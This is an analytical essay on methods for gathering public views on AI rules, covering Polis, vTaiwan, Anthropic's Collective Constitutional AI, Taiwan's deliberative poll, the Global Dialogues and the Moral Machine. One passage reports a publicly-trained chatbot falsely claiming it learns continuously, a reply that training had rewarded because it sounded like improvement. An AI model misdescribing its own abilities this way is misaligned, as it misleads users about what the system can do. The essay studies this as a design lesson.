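Civic AI Conference's *Community Voices on AI* (2026) is a second analysis of the same conversation, based on 61 participants and 551 votes. Both analyses found three groups, and their overall results were close. For example, 51% in one and 49% in the other agreed that families caring for a seriously ill person should be offered AI tools, even imperfect ones. But support by group was 38%, 45% and 100% in the first analysis and 15%, 94% and 0% in the second, a difference that remains however the groups are matched. The statement appears to split participants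 into opposing camps in the second analysis, while the first shows two groups with mixed views and a small one in favour.

Grouping the same voters differently can change which statement wins, even if nobody changes a vote. Suppose the software had divided the 100 voters in the earlier example into two groups of 50, each with 40 supporters of A, and with 38 supporters of B in one group and 37 in the other. Statement A would then score 0.62 and B 0.55.

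Small and colleagues say that Polis needs at least dozens of participants and works better with more. The Oxford vote was near that minimum. The software changes the number of groups only after a new number has come out best four times in a row, but the Uber vote still went from four groups to three to two in its first three days.

Moats and Tseng doubt that the voters ever fell into two separate groups, because opinions formed a continuous spectrum and many people on each side agreed with statements popular on the other. They suspect that showing people two groups encouraged them to take sides, and suggest that the software should always look for at least three. The split appeared slightly before a run of statements praising or attacking Uber, but they acknowledge that this timing cannot show which caused the other. Their own maps leave out disagree votes, which may make the voters look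 less divided than they were.

Tang believes the display has the opposite effect. Tang told MIT Technology Review that when people can see the whole crowd and have no reply button, they "stop wasting time on the divisive statements". Organisers could test this by showing the map to a random half of the participants and hiding it from the others. Small and colleagues wrote in 2021 that no study had yet measured the effect of the different displays.

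### Easy agreement on AI

A score that rewards broad agreement also favors statements that impose few obligations. In the Oxford vote, 78% agreed that people put out of work by AI deserve "real help" with finding another job. Support was lower when a statement specified who must provide that help. Only 42% agreed that companies should not be allowed to replace workers with AI unless they help them find new roles, and 42% disagreed.

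vTaiwan's main consultation on AI produced a similar pattern. In 2023, the year in which Anthropic also used Polis to gather rules for a chatbot, OpenAI funded a project by vTaiwan, the British think tank Chatham House and the AI Objectives Institute. They recruited 528 people internationally, 327 through a youth network and 212 in Taiwan. The international group could suggest any priority for governing AI. The other two considered whether AI should follow universal principles or adapt to local laws and culture on subjects such as women's rights.

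| Group and question | Statements | At least 70% agreement | At least 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| International, any priority | 389 | 307 | 171 |
| Taiwan, universal or local principles | 75 | 43 | 2 |
| Youth, universal or local principles | 51 | 2 | 0 |

On the open question, 79% of the statements reached 70% agreement, compared with 57% and 4% on the narrower one. A typical popular statement called for educating people about the benefits and limitations of generative AI, and it won by 77 votes to 3. Devine and colleagues acknowledge that consensus on broad questions may not hold for narrower decisions. The comparison is imperfect because the participants also differed, and about half of the international group worked in or around AI.

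Counting only agreement also made the youth group look more divided than it was. Its members voted 207 to 55 against ChatGPT giving different answers on women's rights in different countries, but counting agreement misses this clear preference unless someone writes the opposite statement.

The defenders' best example is the insurance rule for Uber, which was specific, would cost someone money, and had support from both sides. In Oxford, 74% backed an independent British body with the power to shut down harmful AI systems, also a substantial proposal. Organisers can follow up vague agreement with a narrower vote or a meeting, which is how vTaiwan is meant to work. In 2023, about 40 people in Taiwan met in person after the online vote and narrowed down the main points for discussion. But no government had committed to act on the outcome, which Devine and colleagues list as a departure from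 vTaiwan's usual process.

### vTaiwan's influence now

Harvard's *vTaiwan* counted 26 uses of the process by August 2018. vTaiwan's own total was "more than 28" by December 2023, so it had probably added only a few cases in five years. A list that its members compiled that month in *Exploring Generative AI in vTaiwan* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2023) has at least seven topics for 2017 but only one each for 2019, 2020 and 2023.

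vTaiwan says that 80% of its cases led to decisive government action. The figure was already 80% in 2018, so it mostly describes the early years. It also does not show how often the government would have acted anyway.

A government office once ran vTaiwan, and staff from the responsible agencies had to take part, according to *vTaiwan*, a page by the Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis. People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI* reports that volunteers now run it without direct government support.

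vTaiwan's members had planned to discuss Taiwan's AI Basic Act in 2024. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs, the government developed the law through expert meetings and talks with industry, academics and other ministries. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, records an ordinary public consultation from July to September 2024. Parliament passed the act in December 2025. vTaiwan did discuss the draft, according to its notes from a hearing of Taiwan's human rights commission (*3/31 監察院國家人權委員會分眾座談*), but it no longer had the direct government backing of its early years. The government held a separate assembly on information integrity in 2024.

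The volunteers are still active. According to a vTaiwan report, they have started holding small meetings on single issues and collect opinions online beforehand. Members voted to use the first meeting to discuss whether the central government should make online deliberation like vTaiwan's a formal part of policymaking.

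## Alignment assemblies

An alignment assembly is a public process that gathers views on how AI should behave or how governments should regulate it. The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that promotes public input into AI, chose the name and began running such processes in February 2023. Its *Alignment Assemblies* lists five from that year. One asked policymakers at a White House summit about AI and democracy, another had members of the American public rank the risks of language models for OpenAI, and a third asked how Creative Commons, which writes licences for sharing creative work, should respond to the use of that work in AI training. A deliberative poll in Taiwan has since been called an alignment assembly too. Because the name describes the purpose of a process rather than its method, it reveals little about whether the results represent the public.

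### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, trains its models with a method called Constitutional AI. The company writes a list of principles, called a constitution. During training, a model compares two draft replies and picks the one that better fits a principle, and the chatbot learns from those choices. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried letting the public write the principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how they collected rules from 1,002 American adults and trained a model on them.

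A survey company matched the sample to the population by age, gender, income and region, but could not match it by race. People qualified only if they had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. The researchers added this screen because pilot runs without it produced a lot of spam. They expected little bias, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But reading and talking about a technology takes more interest than having heard of it, so the screen probably excluded many of the 58%. The people it excluded may also want different rules. At Meta's 2023 forum, chatbot users and non-users differed by 20 to 30 points on one proposal.

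Participants used a modified version of Polis, where they had to cast 30 votes before they could add a statement. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of about 38 votes each. Moderation left 275 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and demands that a constitution could not meet, such as that the AI should report illegal activity, and they reworded some other statements.

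### From votes to rules

Huang and colleagues chose among the 275 statements using Polis's consensus score, which multiplies a statement's support in one group of voters by its support in the other. The lowest score they accepted was 0.723, which a statement would reach with about 85% support in each group. A majority was far from enough, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is not quite right to object that the process involves a kind of majority rule. A statement backed by 90% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one would have had the support of nearly 80% of voters, but it would have scored only 0.54 and failed.

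The researchers based the cut-off on Anthropic's constitution, in which they counted 95 separate ideas. They took the public's top statements until they also had 95, partly because a constitution of similar length was less likely to cause problems in training. If Anthropic's constitution had been longer, "the public's principles" would have included ideas with less support.

Three researchers then merged similar statements. One participant had written that AI should never control humans, another that it should not have the ambition to rule or lead them, and a third that it should not rule them. The researchers combined these and reworded them as a training instruction: "Choose the response that is least likely to control, rule, or lead humans."

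The instruction loses much of the original statement's meaning. Someone who agreed that AI should never control humans may have been thinking of software that decides who gets a benefit or monitors warehouse staff, but the instruction covers only what a chatbot writes. It also replaces "never" with "least likely", so if both drafts are bossy, the less bossy one is preferred. And it could count against a reply that gives firm advice, which few voters can have intended.

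Merging statements also affects how much weight each idea gets. The researchers merged ten statements about bias and objectivity into four so that an idea would not count more just because several people had submitted it. This is reasonable, since participants had not seen everything that others had written. But the researchers left in the many repetitions in Anthropic's own constitution, which uses the word "harmless" six times.

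The finished constitution has 75 principles, and Huang and colleagues estimate that about half of its concepts also appear in Anthropic's. The public's version puts more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. Some of the overlap came from the organisers, who started the vote with 21 statements of their own, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. At least five of those seven are in the public's constitution, nearly word for word. But five principles are too few to explain an overlap of about half, and voters rejected some of the organisers' suggestions, including one that the AI should not act as if it gives professional advice.

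This stage left disagreements out of the constitution. Neither the statement that put the common good above individual rights nor the one that put individual liberty above collective welfare won enough support in both groups, so the constitution does not rank either value above the other. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between principles to the model. For example, one principle calls for replies "without filter", another prohibits helping with unlawful acts, and nobody voted on which should prevail.

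### What changed in the chatbot

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models performed almost identically on tests of language and mathematics, and human raters found them about equally helpful. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes. Its answers were also 2 to 3 points less like those of Americans across the political spectrum, apparently because it declined to give an opinion more often. This isn't necessarily a failure, because people who want an impartial chatbot are not asking it to agree with them.

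These results show that the constitution affected the model, but not that the model did what the voters wanted. *C3AI* (2025) pointed out that researchers had not yet investigated how closely such a model follows any particular principle. The constitution includes the instruction "Choose the response that most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement." In one worrying published example, the researchers asked the public's model whether it could learn new things, and it replied "Absolutely!" and said it was designed to learn continuously. The model trained on Anthropic's constitution said, more accurately, that it could not.

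Whoever proposed that principle presumably wanted an AI that improves, but training rewarded replies that sounded as if the AI was improving. Such replies conflict with the voters' many principles about honesty. The example shows that a statement can win nearly everyone's support and still produce behaviour that few of them would have approved. It is not evidence of how common such failures were, because the researchers wrote the test questions to bring out differences between the models.

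### Taiwan's assembly on information integrity

In March 2024, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs held an assembly on how large online platforms should use AI to deal with false information and deepfakes. The ministry had been a partner in the Alignment Assemblies project since May 2023, but *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (Liu, 2024) classifies the event as a deliberative poll. It was therefore meant to gather considered opinions, though participants had only one afternoon to form them.

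The government texted 200,000 random mobile numbers and received 1,760 valid replies, a rate of 0.9%. The organisers selected participants from these respondents by gender, age and region, and also recruited people directly from digital companies. *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, records Tang, then the minister, describing "more than 450 participants". The ministry's final report, *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, gives the number as 447, of whom 436 completed the surveys.

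The final report suggests that the participants did not match the population in education or occupation, although Tang has said that they did. Only 12% had no more than a high-school education, and 93% needed a computer or the internet for their work, compared with the organisers' target of about 54%. The organisers weighted the results by gender, age and region, which does not correct either problem.

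Participants joined 44 online groups of about ten, 12 of them made up of digital practitioners. Stanford's software moderated the discussions, as at Meta's forum. Each group watched two short videos, discussed the proposals and sent questions to a panel of eight experts. Support for most proposals fell slightly, but one fell sharply:

| Proposal for large platforms | Support before | Support after |
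|---|---|---|
| Make users label AI-generated content | 92.2% | 89.7% |
| Suspend users who seriously break the standards | 91.8% | 86.9% |
| Pay heavy fines for harmful use of AI | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| Stop using AI systems that break the standards, pending review | 90.4% | 83.5% |
| Disclose the algorithms that analyse content and data | 83.1% | 55.6% |

Participants may have realised that disclosure could help fraudsters evade the algorithms or force companies to reveal trade secrets. The ministry's figures include no control group, but discussion or the briefing probably caused most of the 27-point fall, since the control groups in Meta's forum shifted far less.

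One of the four topics was whether to strengthen platforms' self-regulation or government supervision. Afterwards, 85% of participants agreed that platforms should bear "primary responsibility" for the integrity of information, and 86% agreed that the government should. At least 71% must have agreed with both statements, so, as in Meta's forum on smart glasses, the ratings do not show whether participants would choose platforms or the government.

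### Whether the assembly became law

In April 2024, Tang presented three of the most popular demands to Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI: that AI tools identify themselves and cite their sources, that platforms suspend persistent deceivers, and that AI-generated images and videos carry a label or watermark. Taiwan's new anti-fraud act took effect that July. It requires advertising platforms to take measures against fraud, according to *Taiwan*, a guide by the law firm Baker McKenzie. Platforms must also disclose when an advertisement uses AI to imitate a real person, according to Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*.

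Tang says that more than 85% of participants were happy with a package of policies, and "So, it became law." This credits the assembly with much more influence than the evidence supports. The day before the assembly, the Taipei Times (2024) reported that the interior ministry was already drafting a special anti-fraud law. The cabinet approved the package on 9 May, according to Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content* (2024). Fraudulent advertising was not one of the assembly's four topics. The digital ministry's report claims only that the event's results correspond to the draft law.

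The assembly may still have influenced the rule on deepfakes or made it easier for ministers to defend. Comparing the interior ministry's drafts from before and after 23 March could show whether the rule was already there. But the assembly is very unlikely to have revealed a public demand for labels, because 92% of participants supported them before the discussion began.

### The Global Dialogues

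The Collective Intelligence Project now puts most of its questions to the public through the Global Dialogues, which it launched in February 2025. According to the project's *Global Dialogues*, these are online sessions of 15 to 60 minutes, run with Remesh and with Prolific, a company that recruits people for paid online studies. The organisers repeat some questions in every round to track changes, and AI companies, governments and others can submit their own.

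Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, measured how well the first seven rounds matched the world's population. Each round had between 971 and 1,280 participants, and the seventh had 1,022 from 65 countries. Their index is

score = 1 − ½ × Σ|p − q|

where p is a category's share of the sample and q its share of the population. If half of the world lived in cities but 80% of a sample did, the score would be 1 − ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.7, meaning that 30% of the sample is in the wrong category.

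The Global Dialogues score 0.99 for gender and 0.83 for continent. But when the categories combine country, gender and age, they average only 0.34, while a sample of 1,000 could score at most about 0.79. Weighting can correct some of the imbalance, but it makes the results less precise. Hadfield and Konya calculate that after weighting, a typical round is about as precise as a random sample of 189 people. The margin of error is then 7 points instead of 3, and this doesn't include any error that arises because people who take paid online studies may differ from their neighbours.

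Hadfield works at the Collective Intelligence Project and Konya at Remesh, so it is to their credit that they published these figures, which make the project's publicity hard to accept. *Democracy and AI*, the project's review of 2025, calls the Global Dialogues "the world's most representative signal" of what people want from AI. The claim has some basis, since the much larger World Values Survey scores only 0.20 on the same index because it covers fewer countries. But a typical wave of the World Values Survey has an effective sample of about 5,700 people after weighting. The review also reports over 10,000 participants in six rounds during 2025, whereas Hadfield and Konya count about 7,500 in all seven rounds.

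The sixth round of Global Dialogues, in 2025, asked about AI agents, and the organisers developed it with the industry forum that Stanford ran that November. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that about eight in ten respondents preferred agents that ask permission before acting in high-stakes matters such as money or medicine, even if this made them slower. Nearly half wanted stricter rules for AI than for ordinary apps. The forum's participants also wanted to approve an agent's riskier actions. This agreement is more convincing because the Global Dialogues organisers told respondents that asking permission could make an agent slower. However, they didn't specify how much slower, and the two projects shared some organisers.

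Other results are harder to interpret. The sixth-round summary reports that 38% thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives, and that this result had held steady in every round. The review of 2025 gives 58% for "local elected representatives". The word "local" may account for the difference, or the two figures may describe different groups of respondents. Quoting either figure alone as the world's view of AI and democracy would leave out the 20-point difference between them.

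### Speed and reach against learning

The organisers' best argument is that AI companies make decisions quickly and will not wait for a perfect process. In *Alignment Assemblies: Nine Months In*, the Collective Intelligence Project argues that making public input a normal part of AI development is at least as important as perfecting the method. A citizens' assembly takes months to organise and includes a few dozen people from one country, while the Global Dialogues can reach a thousand people in 60 countries, and the vote for Anthropic led to a working model. The organisation also admits that most of these processes are only advisory and online tools exclude people with little digital experience.

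Critics can reply that speed leaves participants little time to learn. Anthropic's voters had a page of instructions and some answers to common questions, but no briefing with opposing arguments and no discussion. Huang and colleagues concede that deliberation might have produced "a more reflective public voice". The Collective Intelligence Project says its Global Dialogues reveal "considered judgments", but this is doubtful for sessions that last an hour at most, and Hadfield and Konya call them a survey.

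In Taiwan, a quick vote on labelling AI content would have come within three points of the result after discussion, but a quick vote on disclosing algorithms would have overstated the support that remained after discussion by 27 points. Initial support was above 80% for both proposals, so the organisers could not have foreseen this difference from the first answers. The results suggest that fast methods are safer for demands whose drawbacks are easy to see than for technical proposals that sound harmless.

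Organisers could combine the two approaches, as vTaiwan does, by discussing the winning statements from a fast vote with a smaller group. More than 300 of the 1,000 Americans in the OpenAI process volunteered for follow-up conversations, so recruitment need not be difficult, although volunteers may be unusually interested in AI. The discussion should also cover what moderators removed. The organisers of the OpenAI process gave "We(humankind) should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL" as an example of a statement they could not act on. A company building AI may have no use for that opinion, but a legislator would want to know how many people share it.

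Huang and colleagues suggest showing participants examples of a model's behavior when the rules will be used to train a chatbot. Voters who had seen the model claim to be learning continuously could have said whether that was what they meant.

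## The Moral Machine: an online game about self-driving cars

Players of the Moral Machine, a website launched by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in June 2016, judged specific car accidents. Researchers then worked out from their choices which rules they seemed to favour, whereas the Americans who wrote principles for Anthropic's chatbot voted on general rules without seeing them applied. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 40 million decisions by 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. The researchers gathered these answers before driverless cars were in wide use, and thought that opinions might well change once such cars had killed people.

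### Thirteen accidents

In every dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes fail, and it must either stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The player sees a drawing of each outcome and clicks on one to answer the question "What should the self-driving car do?" Each group has one to five characters from a cast of 20, which includes a baby, an executive, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. The group the car hits is certain to die, and players can't choose any other outcome, though some on the discussion site Reddit asked why the car couldn't just brake.

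A session has 13 dilemmas. Two dilemmas test each of six factors: people or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or unfit, and high or low social status. The other dilemma is completely random. The software also varies whether the car has to swerve to save a group, whether passengers are at risk or only pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. This gives about 26 million possible dilemmas.

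Players have no role and earn no points. At the end, they see which character they spared most often and how their priorities compare with other people's, and they can share the result. Awad and Dsouza explain in *Inside the Moral Machine* that they modelled the site on personality quizzes and designed it to encourage sharing. The site reached the front page of Reddit twice, and popular video streamers played it for their fans.

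These features attracted players but could also have influenced their answers. A player who learns that she saved fewer old people than average may choose differently in her next session. Awad and colleagues checked for this by analysing only each player's first full session, and found similar results. It is harder to tell how many players chose answers to amuse an audience.

### From choices to weights

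Awad and colleagues used conjoint analysis, a method other researchers later applied to proposals for AI regulation. Players spared the younger group about three times in four, a weight of 0.49, or 49 percentage points. They chose staying on course over swerving only about 53% of the time, a weight of 0.06.

A weight does not show how many people hold a preference. The age weight would be 0.49 if 49% of players always saved the younger group and the rest ignored age, or if every player saved the younger group about three times in four. Only a minority of players favour the young in the first case, but all of them do in the second.

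The weights, and therefore the ranking of the nine factors, also depend partly on which dilemmas the designers include. In the main analysis, dilemmas about age always set a younger group against an older one. The team later added dilemmas with similar groups on both sides, but left them out of the main results. Awad and colleagues expected that giving these dilemmas equal representation would halve the weights for age, gender, fitness, status and species, leave the weight for the number of lives unchanged, and raise those for swerving, legality and passengers. The weight for age would fall from 0.49 to about 0.25, even though respondents' views had not changed.

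### What the players preferred

Players most strongly preferred saving people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also tended to save pedestrians who were crossing legally and people of higher status, though the main analysis of status compared only executives with homeless people. They had weaker preferences for saving women over men, saving pedestrians over passengers, and keeping the car on course.

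The direction of these preferences was the same among men and women, rich and poor, and religious and non-religious players, but their strength varied between countries. Awad and colleagues found three broad clusters of countries, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was weakest in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. Players in the Southern cluster, mostly Latin American countries and places with French influence, had an unusually strong preference for saving women and fit people. Players in countries with more economic inequality treated high-status and low-status characters more unequally.

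Awad and colleagues see these patterns as a sign that the data are reliable. The patterns make it unlikely that people clicked at random, since random clicks would not line up with independent measures of inequality. But they could also appear if the players in every country differed from the rest of the population in the same way.

The preference for the young conflicted with a 2017 proposal by an official German ethics commission to prohibit self-driving cars from choosing victims by age or any other personal feature. Awad and colleagues did not argue that governments should obey the players. In Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics*, the game's creators describe such data as having a "modest yet valuable" role in informing policymakers about their constituents' views. But Awad and colleagues warned in 2018 that a government that gave children no priority would face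 a strong backlash the first time a self-driving car sacrificed children. That prediction assumes that people want cars to take age into account, and the game gave players no way to say that they didn't.

### Adding an option to treat people equally

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested what happens when people can choose to treat both groups equally. In April 2019 they recruited about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, in samples that roughly matched each population by age, gender and ethnicity. They asked directly about each factor, for example whether cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. Participants were randomly assigned to two conditions. After exclusions, 1,129 people had to choose which group to save, while 1,223 could also choose to treat both equally.

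When forced to choose, 87.7% saved women, but 97.9% of those given the third option chose to treat men and women equally. Equal treatment was the most common answer for every factor except the number of lives, where people still preferred to save more. The third option was assigned at random, so differences between the two groups cannot explain the result.

The forced choices went in the same direction as those in the Moral Machine, but the preference for sparing women was much stronger than the weak one in the game. This is probably because participants knew only the victims' gender, while players of the game could also consider who was crossing illegally or whether the car had to swerve.

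One possible weakness is that Bigman and Gray excluded 647 people for failing attention checks, one of which asked whether they had been able to choose equal treatment. People who had no interest in equality may have been more likely to forget that option and fail the check. But the exclusions cannot overturn the result for gender, because even if all 647 had been in the group with three options and had rejected equality, 64% of that group would still have chosen equal treatment.

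Bigman and Gray also worried that people liked the third option because it didn't mention killing. In a second study, with 843 Americans, they reworded it to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted cars to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). Lawfulness was the exception, with 53.1% preferring to spare people who obeyed the law.

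In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One decided only by features of the situation, such as how many people it would save. The other also considered age, gender and status. Most people, 89.9%, chose the first car. This question also had only two options, but that is not a problem in itself if one of them expresses a person's view. However, the question grouped several personal features together, so neither option suited someone who wanted cars to save children but not to favour executives over the homeless.

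### The creators' reply

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues argue in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020) that the third option in the first study sounded better than the other two. The first two options said "kill", while the third only promised equal treatment. They point out that the third could just as accurately have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Even with the milder rewording in the second study, support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower on half of the questions. Wording probably caused much of this drop, but the second study also used a different online panel, so some of it may have come from the change in participants.

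They also argue that players who wanted cars to ignore age could have decided by something else, such as which group was crossing legally. If millions had done so, the weight for age would have been close to zero. This is a reasonable argument against the claim that nearly everyone wanted cars to ignore age. But with a weight of 0.49, about half of players could still have ignored age completely.

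Their best evidence came from an unpublished part of the game. After the 13 dilemmas, players could volunteer to help the researchers understand their decisions. Those who did saw a slider for each of the nine factors. One had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and leaving it in the middle meant valuing both equally. The researchers analysed the answers of 585,531 people who moved at least one slider.

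The slider settings confirmed players' strong preferences for saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, and people crossing legally over those crossing illegally. For gender, fitness, passengers versus pedestrians and swerving, players most often set the slider to equality, which fits their weak preferences in the dilemmas. The slider settings clearly differed from the choices in the dilemmas only on social status. Players had tended to save executives over homeless people, but most often set the slider to treat them equally. Awad and colleagues conclude that these players would probably be unhappy if cars acted on the bias in their choices.

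The sliders are weaker evidence for the four strong preferences than the large number of users suggests. These people volunteered for an extra task, and each slider started at an estimate based on their earlier choices. A player who had saved two groups of children would find the age slider already on the children's side. Awad and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis using only the sliders that people had moved, and got similar results, but this included sliders moved only a little. Still, the starting position did not determine the answers, because many players moved the status slider.

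### What remains in dispute

The two teams disagree less than their exchange suggests. Both found that people want cars to save more lives, and that there is considerable support for treating men and women, fit and unfit people, and rich and poor equally. Even on lawfulness, a narrow majority in Bigman and Gray's second study sided with the game's players. The main remaining disagreement is about age.

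A later study supported the game's result on age, even though Bigman co-wrote it. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) point out that "treat equally" doesn't tell a car what to do, because a car that ignores gender still has to hit either the man or the woman. So they replaced the vague third option with specific rules that ignore who the victims are: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. The alternation option stated plainly who would die.

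They asked 102 people about age, gender and status, testing each with all three impartial rules. Participants chose the impartial rule 76% of the time when it was to stay on course, 67% when it was to choose at random and 61% when it was to alternate. The next table compares their results with those from Bigman and Gray's second study and the sliders.

| Factor | Ignore the factor, Bigman and Gray's study 2 | Follow an impartial rule, Paulo and colleagues | Most common slider position |
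|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 92.6% | 89.5% | Equal |
| Social status | 84.7% | 73.5% | Equal |
| Age | 61.1% | 41.2% | Favours the young |

In the first study, which used more attractive wording, 77.3% wanted cars to treat young and old equally. The drop from 77% to 41% shows how much the result for age depends on how the question describes equality. However, a random sample of 102 people would have a margin of error of about 10 points, so Paulo and colleagues' 41% does not rule out an even split. Some participants may also have wanted cars to ignore age but disliked the rule on offer.

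The exchange shows that a large majority can pick one side in a forced choice even when almost nobody wants the rule that choice seems to support. The 87.7% who saved women were saying which outcome they would pick if they had to, which is useful only if someone does have to pick. A government regulating cars doesn't have to, because it can forbid them to consider gender. The exchange doesn't show that people want equality in everything, since they wanted to save more lives in every version. Adding a third option also doesn't make the question neutral, because its wording can affect the answer too. Designers of questionnaires on AI rules should therefore let people reject the comparison, tell them what they would give up by doing so, and try more than one wording on randomly chosen parts of the same sample.

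Some researchers have taken the criticism into account. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) let groups discussing a self-driving car choose to treat all lives equally. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) compared people's judgments when dilemmas had two options and when they had four, including a compromise.

Others still use the game's weights as a standard for human values. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) scores language models by how far their weights are from the players'. A model that gives no weight to social status scores worse, even though players most often chose equality when given a slider. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) uses the game's country scores, including those for status, to audit robots run by language models. The country scores are easy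 to misread. Japan scores 0.00 for saving more people because the scale sets the lowest of 117 countries to zero. In the original data, even the lowest national weights were roughly 0.4, a clear preference for saving more people.

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) treats 137 countries as voters to test methods of collective choice, so it matters less there whether the weights are right.

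### Why 2.3 million players are not enough

About 70% of the players were men, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the players chose to take part and might not represent their countries. They reweighted the American players by age, gender, income and education to match census data, and only the preference for saving pedestrians changed much. But reweighting assumes that a young male graduate who plays the game has the same views as one who doesn't.

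It is tempting to think that millions of answers make up for such problems. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows why they don't. The difference between the average in a dataset and the true average in the population is exactly

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here N is the size of the population and n is the number of people in the data. The standard deviation σ measures how much opinions vary, and is 0.5 for a yes-or-no question on which the public is evenly split. ρ (rho) is the correlation between taking part and holding the opinion. Random selection keeps ρ close to zero, typically around 1/√N, but when people select themselves it can be much further from zero.

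Suppose all 2.3 million players came from a country with 250 million adults, the country was evenly split, and ρ was 0.005. These assumptions are only illustrative, because the real game had players all over the world and its correlation is unknown. The square root is then √(247.7/2.3), or about 10.4, and the error is 0.005 × 10.4 × 0.5 = 0.026, or 2.6 percentage points. That is about 40 times the usual margin of error for 2.3 million people, which is 0.06 points.

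A random sample of m people has an average squared error of about σ²/m. Setting this equal to the squared error in Meng's formula gives the size of the random sample that would be equally accurate:

m = n / ((N − n) × ρ²) = 2.3 / (247.7 × 0.000025) ≈ 370

In this illustration, 2.3 million volunteers give an estimate about as accurate as one from 370 people chosen at random. Very little self-selection is enough to cause this loss of accuracy. A correlation of 0.005 would arise if 97 of every 10,000 people on one side of the question played the game and 87 of every 10,000 on the other side did.

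Meng found a correlation of about this size in a large survey on the 2016 American presidential election, where Trump's voters were slightly less likely to report their choice. He calculates that with the same correlation, answers from 2.3 million voters would be about as accurate as answers from 400 randomly chosen ones. Adding more volunteers helps little. If ρ were 0.05, data from half of the population would still be no more accurate than a random sample of 400. A 2021 blog post about Meng's work, *unrepresentative big surveys*, notes that bias stops mattering when the data cover 99% of the population but is very hard to overcome with less.

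Researchers cannot calculate the correlation from the data alone, because the data cover only people who took part. Meng could calculate it because the election result showed how people had voted, but there has never been a vote on whom self-driving cars should save.

An error of a few points could reverse a close result, such as the 53% to 47% preference for staying on course, but would barely affect the preference for the young. Players saved the younger group about three times in four. If the public were evenly split, people who favour the young would have to be about three times as likely to play as those who don't, which is hard to believe. Bigman and Gray's forced choices also leaned in the same direction in much more representative samples. The missing option therefore probably distorted the game's main results more than self-selection did, and adding more players could not have corrected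 that distortion.

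## Scenario games about advanced AI

Players of a scenario game make up their own moves, so they can propose things the designers never thought of, whereas players of the Moral Machine could only choose between two outcomes drawn by its designers. The US Navy ran a scenario game for a week in March 2017 to collect ideas about a world with machines more intelligent than people. In Intelligence Rising, which researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began developing soon afterwards, small groups play governments and AI companies racing to build such machines. Games like these can turn up options and consequences that a pollster would miss, but players' moves should not be treated as votes.

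### How the Navy's game worked

The Navy called its game Design for Maritime Singularity. The "singularity" is a hypothetical point at which AI overtakes human intelligence and nobody can predict what follows. The organisers worried that AI would leave people behind. They also worried that the Navy's chain of command would fail to cope with a more complex world, because the few people at the top can only handle so many decisions.

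Anyone could sign up for the game. Its sponsor, the Office of Naval Research, asked for "people from all walks of life" in its announcement and hoped for more than 1,000 (Duffie, 2017, *Crowdsourced Collaboration*). Another invitation, *Design for Maritime Singularity-MMOWGLI* (Diaz, 2017), told people not to worry if they weren't technologists.

The game ran on MMOWGLI (Massive Multiplayer Online Wargame Leveraging the Internet), a platform that the Navy had used since 2011 for problems such as piracy off Somalia. Brutzman explains in *MMOWGLI Game for Crowd-sourcing Counter-Piracy Solutions* that players watch a short video about the problem, then post ideas on "cards" of up to 140 characters. Other players can reply with a card that builds on the idea, counters it, takes it in another direction or asks for expert help. These cards get replies too, forming chains.

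Players who contributed to a promising chain may be invited to write an "action plan", which sets out who would do what, when, where and how. Other players comment on the plan and give it one to three thumbs up. After the game, the Office of Naval Research and other parts of the Navy consider adopting the best ideas.

Players earn points when other people respond to a card they posted, but not for posting it. They can earn more by working on an action plan, according to *How Gamification Can Break Down Bureaucracy and Address Real World Problems* (2016), and a leaderboard shows who is ahead. They play under invented names, so a junior officer can contradict an admiral without either knowing the other's rank.

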